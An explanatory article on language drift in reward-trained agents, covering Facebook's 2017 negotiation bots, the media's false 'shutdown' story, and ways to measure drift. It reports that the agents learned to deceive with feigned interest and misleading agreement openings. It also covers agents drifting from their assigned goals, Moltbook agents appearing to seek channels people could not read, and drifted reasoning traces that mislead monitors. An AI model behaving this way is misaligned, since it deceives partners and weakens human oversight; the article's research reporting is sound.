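# Language drift: how training agents for task reward changes their natural language

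## What is language drift?

In an experiment from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), a program translated a French caption meaning "a child sitting on a rock formation" into English as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". A second program, given only that English, correctly produced the German *ein Kind sitzt auf einem Felsen* ("a child is sitting on a rock"). The researchers had first trained both programs to translate ordinary sentences, and nothing in the training data linked "punk" with a child. The first program started using the word this way during a second round of training, when its score depended only on the quality of the second program's German translation.

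Language drift is a change in which a trained agent's language moves away from the human language it started with, as a result of further training on a task. An agent is a program that acts towards a goal, and here it acts mostly by sending messages. The further training uses a task reward, which scores only the outcome of the task, not the wording of the messages. Drift can damage grammar, change what words refer to, or give a fluent and true sentence an implication that only the agent's training partner picks up.

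Language drift took shape as a research subject between 2017, when negotiating agents at Facebook slid into broken English, and about 2021. Experiments in those years used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and were tiny by present standards. Interest has since returned with large language models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) apply the term to nonstandard, ungrammatical and occasionally illegible language in current models. They find it above all in reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself before answering. They exclude cases where a model repeats a single word because an automatic scorer happens to rate the repetition highly. They grant that this is drift in the narrowest sense, but they are interested in new usage that has some internal consistency.

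### Imitation first, then reward

In nearly all of this work, researchers train agents on human text, then fine-tune them in a simulated task. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) already called this a standard pipeline in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*.

Stage one produces a language model, which is a probability distribution over messages. It gives every possible message a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The model builds each number word by word, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models after this first stage, sets out:

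$$P(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $m$ is a message of $T$ words, and each factor is the probability of the next word given the words before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the words people wrote become more probable. A model that has seen enough English dialogue assigns a much higher probability to "is it a cat?" than to "is cat?".

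An agent trained only by imitation is fluent but not very useful. Lu and colleagues give the example of restaurant-booking systems that recommend generic places. The second stage of training therefore rewards the agent for results. Ideally the agent would talk with a person, but this stage needs more conversations than people can supply, so researchers usually substitute a second program. In self-play, agents practise with copies of themselves or with other trained agents.

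The simplest setting for language drift is the reference game. In the version from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), the game draws two images at random and marks one as the target. The speaker, the agent that writes the message, sees both images and knows which is the target. The listener, the agent that acts on the message, sees the same images without the mark and picks one. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 otherwise. The translation experiment has the same structure. Its speaker translated French into English, its listener translated the English into German, and the speaker's reward was the log probability the listener gave to the correct German sentence. Both agents kept learning throughout, which is called joint training.

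To turn a reward into a change in the speaker, most of these experiments used a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. In one line:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\big]$$

The speaker, with parameters $\theta$, sees a situation $x$ and writes message $m$ with probability $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$. The message earns a reward $R$, which is compared with a baseline $b$, such as the average reward of recent messages. $J$ is the expected reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. In practice, the program samples a batch of messages, lets the listener act on each, and collects the rewards. It then makes messages that earned more than the baseline more probable and those that earned less, less probable.

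The reward enters the formula as a single number that multiplies the whole message. Suppose the speaker asks "is it a cat?" in one game and "is cat?" in another, and the listener understands both. Both messages then get the same factor $(R - b)$, and no other term favours the complete question. Stage one did favour it, but in the plain form of the recipe, stage one is over by this point. Lu and colleagues likewise argue that agents that optimise only for finishing the task have no incentive to preserve the language they began with.

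Today's language models are trained in a longer version of the same sequence. Lambert's textbook lists three kinds of training after the initial one: imitation of good answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), which scores a model only on whether its final answer passes a correctness check. The newer algorithms are closely related to the old one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a variant of GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, reduces to REINFORCE with only one update per batch. The baseline is then the average reward over several answers to the same prompt.

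### Perplexity, BLEU and KL divergence

Three quantities recur in the study of drift. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(m) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives the three words of a message the probabilities 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, the message has probability 1/100 and its perplexity is the cube root of 100, about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely words. Researchers look for drift by computing the perplexity of an agent's messages under a separate model that has had no task training. A rise suggests that the messages are becoming less like ordinary text. Perplexity does not measure whether a message fits its subject. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a speaker that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" could pass a fluency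 test by saying "democracy is a political system".

BLEU, a standard score in machine translation, measures how much an output overlaps with a reference translation. It combines the shares of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words that also occur in the reference, with a deduction for outputs that are too short. The score is usually given out of 100. In the message about the punk, four of the eight words match the reference "a child sitting on a rock formation" (a repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it). Two of its seven word pairs also match, "sitting on" and "on a", but none of its runs of three do. BLEU is meant for whole collections of sentences, and there the drift was clear. After training on the task reward alone, the speaker's English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38, while the pair's German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51.

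Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two entire distributions instead of scoring one text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{m} P(m)\,\log\frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}$$

Imagine a speaker with only two messages at its disposal. Before task training it writes "is it a cat?" with probability 0.9 and "is cat?" with probability 0.1; call this $P$. After training the two are equally likely; call this $Q$. With natural logarithms,

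$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

If training had changed nothing, the result would be 0. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so their order matters. If the probability of the full question falls to 0.01, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ rises to about 3.8, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The divergence in the other order never exceeds $\ln 10$, about 2.3, even if the speaker stops using the full question entirely.

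The two orders have different uses. A KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the divergence between the trained model and its pretrained version, commonly puts the trained model first. Sullivan and Koller put human language first when they define drift as a quantity:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

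$P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of what people would write in response to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the model. The definition is useful in proofs, but experiments need proxies for $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ because nobody can compute it.

Using this definition, Sullivan and Koller prove that the two stages of the recipe differ in how much drift they permit. Under RLVR, the expected reward depends only on the probability of the right answer, summed over all the reasoning traces that might lead to it. A model can therefore move its traces arbitrarily far from human language without losing reward, so the possible drift has no upper bound. Imitation training pulls the model towards a fixed body of text. That text may itself be some way from everyday language, but the distance does not grow, so the drift stays below a finite limit. A given run need not drift, and Sullivan and Koller state explicitly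 that RLVR does not by itself cause drift.

### What language drift is not

Agents can also invent a code from nothing. In the 2016 reference game, untrained speakers started with a vocabulary of meaningless symbols, and every version of the pair learned to pick the right image at least 99 per cent of the time. Some speakers used only two symbols for pictures of 463 kinds of object, and these seemed to roughly separate living things from everything else. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had one agent question another about 64 objects that varied in colour, shape and style. Given a large vocabulary, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and assigned each object its own pairs of symbols. The code worked almost perfectly in training but failed on about three quarters of the tests with new objects. The two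 agents may not even understand such a code the same way, and *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies do not check this as long as the agents coordinate.

Research on invented codes and research on language drift use many of the same games and rewards, and many of the same researchers work on both. Research on invented codes starts with agents that know no human language, while drift research starts with agents that already know one and studies how much of it they keep during training.

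Human languages change too, and linguists have long called some of that change "drift", so a shift in meaning doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. After Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni gave one of their speakers some training in ordinary object names, it used "dolphin" for a picture of open sea. All ten people who saw the word chose the right picture, because they also associated dolphins with the sea. People would find it harder to connect "punk" with a toddler. Change in a human language also usually spreads through a community whose members must keep understanding one another, while language drift can happen entirely between two programs in a single training run, with no person taking part.

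The third related concept is goal drift, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define in *Technical Report* as an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, gave them goals such as minimising carbon emissions, and then sent them messages from unhappy stakeholders who wanted profits. All four models strayed to some degree. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, newer models mostly kept to their goals, but several strayed after taking over a portfolio and conversation history from a weaker model that had already strayed. Neither experiment changed the models' parameters, and an agent can abandon its goal without any change in its English. In language drift, by contrast, the agent usually gets better at its goal while its English gets worse.

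### Why readability matters

Drift matters because most agents are meant to work with people, and success with a training partner is a poor guide to success with people. It might be harmless if agents only talked to each other. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) started with a speaker that had learned to caption pictures, and tested it in a reference game where a listener uses the caption to choose between two similar images. Human listeners chose the right image 78 per cent of the time. The speaker was then trained on the task reward, with nothing to keep its language from drifting. After that, the artificial listener trained alongside it chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, but people did so only 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

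Milder forms of language drift are a nuisance to people who use large language models for work. Sullivan and Koller quote the sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge." Users have nicknamed this style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. They have built translators for it, and some instruct their models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted vocabulary and grammar for technical manuals. Sullivan and Koller treat the style as language drift, which is plausible, but their experiments used far smaller models and do not show which part of Claude's training produced it.

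Drift also makes agents harder to check. To learn why a model took some action, or what it is likely to do next, a developer can read its reasoning trace or have a second model read traces in bulk. Both methods depend on the words in the trace meaning roughly what they mean elsewhere. Readers can tell when a trace is illegible, but a trace in good English whose terms have changed meaning can mislead them without giving them any reason to suspect it.

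## What did Facebook's 2017 negotiation experiment do and find?

Facebook's researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people in English, and they ran into language drift while building them. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents first to imitate human negotiators and then to win better deals. They took two precautions to keep the agents' English human-like, and by their own measure it drifted only slightly. The garbled exchange that later made the project famous came from earlier runs and does not appear in the paper.

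### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each type of item, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to that player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the two cannot both score 10. They exchange typed messages until one marks the deal as done. Each then separately enters who gets what, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

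In one game from the paper, an agent and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. To the agent, the hats were worth 5 points each and the other items were worth nothing. To the person, the books were worth 1 point each, and the hats and the ball were worth 2 each. The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else, which would have left the person with 2 points. The person refused and claimed that the ball was worthless. The agent then wrote, "I need the hats and you can have the rest", and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

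The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a perfect score. The dialogues covered 2,236 scenarios (combinations of items and values), and the researchers kept 252 of these for testing. People reached a deal 80.1 per cent of the time and scored 6.0 on average. Their messages averaged under eight words, so the agents had to learn only a narrow range of English.

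### Imitation, reward and planning

The agent was a small recurrent network. It received six numbers, the count and value of each type of item, and learned to predict the conversation word by word. A second part of the network read the finished conversation and predicted the final division. Each human dialogue served as two training examples, one from each player's side. Training minimised a sum of two errors:

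$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{j} \log p_\theta(o_j \mid x, g)$$

$g$ stands for the items and their values, $x_t$ for the word at position $t$, and $o_j$ for one of the six numbers that describe the division. The first term rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, and the second for predicting the division they agreed on. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5.

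This supervised model wrote fluent English but bargained badly. Lewis gives an example in *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides for a talk on the project: when a partner wanted everything, the model replied, "Sounds good to me!"

In the next stage the agent practised against another copy of the supervised model. REINFORCE updated the agent after each simulated negotiation, with a separate factor for each word:

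$$R_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

Here $r$ is the score for the deal, $\mu$ is the running average of past scores, and $T$ is the length of the dialogue. With $\gamma$ set to 0.95, words near the end counted most. If the average was 6 and the agent scored 10, the factor was 4 for the last word and about 1.4 for a word twenty places earlier.

Like any task reward, the score did not depend on wording, and the two precautions made up for this. One was to have the agent practice with a fixed partner, whose parameters never changed. Lewis and colleagues chose this because they had found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language", a finding they report in one sentence without measurements. Facebook's June 2017 blog post, *Deal or no deal? Training AI bots to negotiate*, adds that the two agents had developed "their own language for negotiating". A fixed partner cannot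 learn a new code, so an invented expression helps the agent only if the partner already responds well to it.

The second precaution was to keep training the model to imitate people. After every four reinforcement updates, the researchers made one supervised update on a batch of 16 examples from the human data, which made human sentences more probable again. The whole stage used 4,086 simulated conversations.

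The paper's other innovation, dialogue rollouts, was used during play and changed no parameters. Before each turn, the agent sampled ten candidate messages from its own network. For each one, it simulated the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides, and averaged the scores, giving less weight to outcomes on which the two players seemed unlikely to agree. It then sent the candidate with the highest average. In an example from Lewis's slides, the partner offers one book and wants the rest. Accepting leads to 2 points in both simulations. Replying "No way, I need all 3 hats" leads to 9 points in one and 6 in the other, an average of 7.5, so the agent refuses.

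### Results against the model and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the agent against people on the held-out scenarios. The people were told that their partners were human, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. In each pair of scores below, the agent's score comes first, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent | Score against supervised model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
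|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning did well against the kind of partner it had practised with. Against people, reinforcement learning lowered the agent's average score from 4.7 to 4.3, because more negotiations failed. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning beat imitation against people holds for completed deals (6.4 points against 6.2) and for the gap between the agent's score and its partner's, but not for the average over all games. Rollouts alone gave the best average against people. The agent that used both methods outscored its human partners, but 43 per cent of its negotiations ended without a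 deal.

The main reason was that these agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The supervised model often gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. In one conversation on Lewis's slides, the agent says "I will take the balls and hat" four times, and its partner asks whether it is reading the replies.

Two of the same researchers, Yarats and Lewis (2017), later found in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* that an agent trained with a similar mixture of reward and imitation repeated a message in 12 per cent of its dialogues. An agent with a new design, in which the reward could change what it proposed but not how it worded the proposal, repeated a message in 1 per cent.

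The agents also bid for items they had no use for. In the game described earlier, the first offer claimed four books that were worthless to the agent, and giving them up later looked like a compromise. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of such feigned interest, without a count, and conclude that the agents had "learnt to deceive". Nobody had programmed the tactic. An agent can learn it without a sophisticated view of the other player's mind, by learning that a large opening demand followed by a concession tends to increase its reward. The tactic also doesn't require language drift, because the offer means what it would mean from a person.

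In another tactic, which comes closer to drift, agents began some messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposed different terms. Human partners found this frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent's predictions favoured such openings because, in the human data, they usually came at the end of a negotiation, when partners rarely objected. Yarats and Lewis later saw the behaviour only in agents that used rollouts, which suggests it came more from planning against a simulated partner than from a lasting change in the agent's language.

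### How far the English moved

Lewis and colleagues checked the agents' language by measuring how well each agent predicted messages written by people. Perplexity on the test dialogues, where higher means worse prediction, was 5.47 for the supervised model and 5.86 after reinforcement learning. They caution that the increase may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language. An agent that has learned to hold out for better deals will assign a lower probability to a person's message accepting a poor offer, even if the agent's grammar is intact.

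The small increase in perplexity is also compatible with a large change in behaviour, such as frequent repetition. Suppose an agent wrote like the supervised model half the time and sent the same stock demand the other half. It would give almost any human message half the probability that the supervised model does. For an eight-word message, that raises perplexity by a factor of $2^{1/8}$, or about 9 per cent.

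Human ratings of the agent's English are more direct evidence, and they hardly changed after reinforcement learning. In the follow-up by Yarats and Lewis, people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. An agent of the original type averaged 3.56 before reinforcement learning and 3.52 after it, while human partners averaged 3.85.

He, Chen and colleagues had less success with the same game. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), they ran Facebook's code with a fixed partner but without the supervised updates. People rated how human the agent's behaviour seemed, again from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.7, against 3.8 for the supervised model. The agent reached a deal in 33 per cent of negotiations, against 70 per cent for the supervised model. Even with a fixed partner, it typically settled on an offer and repeated a sentence such as "i need the ball."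 The choice of reward also mattered. When He and colleagues rewarded equal outcomes instead of the agent's own points, still without supervised updates, the rating was 3.2 and 79 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal.

The agent's language could degrade even with both precautions in place. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, rebuilt the experiment with a somewhat different network, a fixed partner and the same four-to-one mixture of updates. Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and the number of different replies the agent used across the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The agent had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball, because the simulated partner would eventually yield. Lewis's slides also list sensitivity to hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update) and divergence from human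 language as drawbacks of the method. The figure of 5.86 is best read as the result of one carefully tuned run.

These were all small networks. Liao, Tomlin and Klein returned to the game with large language models in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024). They repeatedly fine-tuned the models on a filtered selection of the models' own dialogues. The gains carried over to people much better than in 2017, and the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as much with human partners as the models they started from.

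### Where "balls have zero to me" came from

The Atlantic published the famous exchange on 20 June 2017, in an article that Nextgov also ran under the title *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*. An agent called Bob sends messages such as "i can i i everything else" followed by a row of full stops. Another, called Alice, answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and continues in the same way. The article presents the exchange as a negotiation that Facebook had observed.

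Almost the same lines as in the exchange appear in Lewis's slides under the heading "Goal-based training", shortly before the slides list the two remedies, fixing one model and interleaving supervised updates. Lewis also told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some initial experiments the team had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, and that after thousands of conversations they began using words in ways that people would not. The exchange therefore came from runs without the precautions, not from the agents whose scores appear in the paper. The broken English on both sides fits this account, because a fixed partner trained on human dialogues would probably have written more ordinary sentences, although strange input can make such a model write strangely too.

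It is harder to tell whether the agents were telling each other anything. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, told the magazine Fast Company that agents invent codewords. Snopes and Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* both quote his example: "if I say 'the' five times", the listener takes it to mean five copies of an item. Repetition could carry a number in this way, but Batra was describing a kind of code, not translating this exchange, in which the word "the" never occurs.

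The transcript gives mixed support for this reading. Four of Alice's six messages repeat "to me" eight times and then break off after one more "to", as if they had hit a length limit. Eight is more than the number of items in any game the paper describes. Bob's messages look more like a code, because the number of times "i" follows "you" varies (one, five and three), but Alice's replies barely change. Neither The Atlantic's article nor Lewis's slides gives the items, their values or the final deal for this game, so readers cannot check whether the repetitions matched quantities.

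A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes ended in a deal, and Lewis told Snopes that the agents had a simple language "in some sense". Deals are only weak evidence of communication on their own. Both agents had to enter the same division, but two agents trained together could also learn a default split and use it regardless of the messages.

In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that the repetition reminded him of what Google Translate produced at the time when people fed it nonsense. He was willing to call the agents' system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but thought it probably did not resemble a new human language and said there was too little information to tell. A proper test would change the number of repetitions in a message and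 check whether the other agent then entered a different division.

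## How did news reports come to say that Facebook shut its bots down?

The shutdown story grew over about six weeks from one remark about how Facebook had trained its agents. Before publishing anything, the researchers had stopped some early runs and changed the training. Journalists, often working from one another's articles, first wrote that the researchers had adjusted a model, then that they had stopped the bots, and finally that engineers had panicked and shut them down.

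### June 2017: a remark in a blog post

Facebook announced the project on 14 June in a blog post about negotiation. Near the end, Lewis and colleagues mentioned the private language that had led them to keep one of the two models fixed. The first reports did not mention it. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) focused on bargaining, and Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* described the agents as "speaking grammatical English", which was accurate for the agents in the paper.

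A day later, Adrienne LaFrance's Atlantic article *An Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language* made the remark the main story. LaFrance called it "a buried line", in a passage that Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted the next day. The article correctly reported that the researchers "had to tweak" a model to stop the agents from diverging. But its headline presented the private language as the main result, whereas Facebook had mentioned it only as a fault in a set-up the company had abandoned.

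The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), published on 19 June, qualified the claim in its title with "well, kinda" and called the language "mostly gibberish", though it added that the bots had created it "without human input". The next day, LaFrance's second article, which Nextgov reprinted, compared the transcript to the secret languages of twins. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that after other adjustments the bots' English had stayed readable but they had bargained badly. Readers could thus learn as early as June that the researchers were trying different training settings.

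### July: "Then they stopped it"

On 14 July Fast Company's design site published an article by Mark Wilson, who had interviewed Lewis and Batra. Wilson explained that Facebook had chosen to require plain English because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The article's blunter opening summary, which Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017) quotes, said that the researchers realised their bots were chattering in a new language, and "Then they stopped it." "It" could mean the chatter or the bots, and later writers took it to mean the bots. Wilson also wrote, in a passage that Snopes quotes, that the researchers had "made a mistake in programming", which made a choice of reward sound like a malfunction.

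The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017), a timeline for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, lists what followed. On 24 July Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on 25 July that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, so Facebook and the dangers of AI were now in the news together.

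On 21 July, Digital Journal used "shut down" in a headline, *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*. Two versions of the article's opening survive in reposts. In a blog's copy, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), the researchers shut the system down when they realised it was no longer using English. In the copy that EEJournal posted on 28 July, they did so because "it prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". The two sentences before that explanation are identical in both copies, so somebody rewrote one version to make the other, but it is unclear which came first. Neither includes the reason Lewis had given Fast Company. On the same day, IFLScience wrote that Facebook had "pulled the plug".

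### The weekend of 29 July

Most Indian outlets took the story from the news agency IANS. Sneha traced the agency's version to a Tech Times article of 30 July, which linked to an Inquisitr article of 29 July. Inquisitr had taken the bots' exchange from Fast Company and added a comparison to Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The agency's text, which FactorDaily published, quotes Tech Times as reporting that Facebook acted "because things got out of hand". It still includes the change to the training, but as a step after the shutdown, when researchers forced the systems to speak English. It also places the incident days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, although Facebook had described it in June. Part of the wording seems to come from The Next Web. In both texts the bots "deviate from the scripted norms" and create a language "without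 human input", but the agency's text omits The Next Web's qualifiers "well, kinda" and "mostly gibberish".

The claim that Facebook's engineers panicked first appeared in BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI*. BGR wrote that Facebook "had no choice but to shut down the system" because nobody could understand the bots, and it referred to "the events of this weekend", as if they had just happened. It cited no source for either claim. Its quotation from Bob, "I can can I I everything else", has an extra "can". Fast Company's article has the same error, so BGR probably took the line from there or from someone who had copied it.

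By Monday 31 July the story was in national newspapers. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) originally began "Facebook has shut down two artificial intelligences", an opening that Kirkpatrick (2017) reposted that day on the robotics site Robohub. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

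Some outlets ran accurate articles under alarming headlines, which gave the wrong impression to anyone who read only the headline. Global News's *Facebook pulls plug on AI bots* said that nobody had feared a plot by the bots and that the researchers just wanted programs that could talk to people. SlashGear's *Facebook's AIs Made Their Own Language, But Researchers Killed It* explained that the team had added a requirement to use English.

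### The researchers reply

Batra answered on Facebook that Monday evening. Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots 'invent own language'* (2017) quotes much of his post, in which he called some of the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He pointed out that research on agents that invent languages went back decades, and that changing an experiment's settings is not "shutting down AI". If it were, he argued, every researcher who stops a job on a computer would be shutting down AI. Lewis made the same comparison to Snopes in almost the same words, and added, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down."

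Journalists were correcting the story by then too. Tom McKay's Gizmodo article *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (2017) compared its spread to a game of telephone. On 1 August the BBC's Chris Baraniuk examined the claims. He concluded that the networks were trying to modify human language to make their exchanges more successful, and that whether this worked "was another matter", as quoted in The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media*. The Independent changed its opening to "Facebook abandoned an experiment" and added a note that fear had played no part, but kept "shut down" in the headline.

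### Which parts were true?

The claim that the bots invented a language started with Facebook's own post. Whether it was right depends on what counts as a language, which LaFrance had asked Mark Liberman in June. In his full answers on Language Log, Liberman accepted the word only in a loose sense, because the system existed only as text and it was unclear whether it had words, phrases and sentences of the usual kind. He also expected it to be short-lived, calling it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident", and offered to bet a substantial sum that neither the bots nor any direct descendant of their code would be around in ten years. In the comments, Andrew Usher distinguished "language" in general from "a language", arguing that one person's way of speaking is language but nobody counts it as a separate one.

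Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and an intern at OpenAI, was more dismissive, telling The Register that agents with very limited tasks develop something closer to Morse code, "very simple and never language-like". All of these commentators were judging from a few lines of output, which weren't enough to show whether the agents were exchanging information.

**Some reports claimed that the bots' language was more efficient than English.** Digital Journal translated Bob's "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three and you have everything else", and called the bots' version more logical. The original and the translation are both eight words long. Digital Journal got "three" by counting the i's after "can" and ignoring the two before it. Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart* suggested that "iii" might stand for "want"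 or "orange", but the game had no oranges.

Batra compared the code to human shorthand and explained that the agents had "no reward to sticking to English language". But the lack of a reward for English does not show that the code was quicker or clearer than English, and neither the paper nor the researchers' public statements compare the two.

Lewis flatly denied that the engineers had panicked. He had an interest in denying it, but the June documents support him. Before anyone had accused the team of panicking, the researchers had given a practical reason in their blog post for keeping one model fixed, and had reported results in the paper from agents trained that way. They must therefore have changed the training before 14 June, at least a month before Musk's speech.

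Facebook ended some runs early but did not close the project. Lewis told Snopes, "We stopped those experiments", and said the researchers used other techniques to make the bots work as intended. Facebook released the code with the paper, and Yarats and Lewis published a follow-up on the same game later that year. When Sneha asked Wilson whether Facebook had shut the system down, he replied that he understood it had been reprogrammed, and added, "Do you shut it down for a moment to do so? I mean, probably?"

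The corrections also contained mistakes. The Register wrote that Facebook had found and fixed a software bug, but the reward had worked as written and did not measure the quality of the English. Quartz wrote that Facebook had abandoned one prototype and built a smarter bot, which exaggerates a change in training. McKay repeated Fast Company's statement that the system was a "generative adversarial network", a technique in which one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from real examples. Facebook's agents instead learned by imitation and reinforcement.

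Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that the big corporate laboratories shared the blame for such episodes because they promoted their work aggressively. Facebook's post gives some support to this, since it referred to the agents' "own language" and claimed that they could "think intelligently about what to say".

### The story returns

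The original claim kept circulating after the corrections. Fox News ran BGR's text, Wehner (2017), as *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI*, dated 26 September, eight weeks after Batra's post. In 2021 the story spread again on social media, and USA Today rated it partly false.

The Facebook story came up again in early 2026, when the press discovered Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post. Some agents appeared to want encrypted channels that people could not read, and one technology site reported that an AI was urging others to invent a secret language. Jeremy Kahn (2026) asked Batra about the resemblance for a Fortune article, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. "It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out over and over again", Batra replied. He thinks people read intentions into behaviour that has a mechanical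 explanation.

Unlike Facebook's agents, those on Moltbook were language models that had already been trained, and posting there did not change the models' parameters, so their behavior was not language drift. Kahn argues that they were producing what a bot on such a site might write, based on the science fiction and forum posts in their training data. Batra noted that this data probably also included news coverage of his own experiment.

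Some of the evidence did not come from agents acting on their own. A researcher looked into the three most widely shared screenshots about private communication, linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the post in the third did not exist. Kahn corrects the shutdown story too, but repeats the eight-word translation and the claim that the 2017 code was efficient.

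## How is drift detected and measured?

The commentators who argued over the Facebook transcript could not tell whether the bots were exchanging information, partly because nobody knew what each message was meant to convey. Later researchers used games in which they decided what the speaker had to convey. They could then compare each message with what a person would have written, and check whether anyone besides the training partner understood it.

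### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three types of drift and proposed a way to detect each. Their examples come from a game played with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. After training on the task reward alone, one speaker began a message with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. To detect structural drift, the researchers computed $\log p(m)$, the log probability of each message under a separate language model not trained on the task. Perplexity uses the same sum but averages it over words. Facebook's earlier test did the reverse and measured how well the agent predicted people's sentences.

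A fluency score does not detect semantic drift, in which a message no longer literally describes what it is about. For example, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to mean the ground. The sentence is ordinary English, so a language model scores it as fluent. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in their translation experiment. A speaker with a fluency term in its reward wrote slightly more probable English than one that was also rewarded for matching its messages to images, but the first speaker's messages were further from the human translations.

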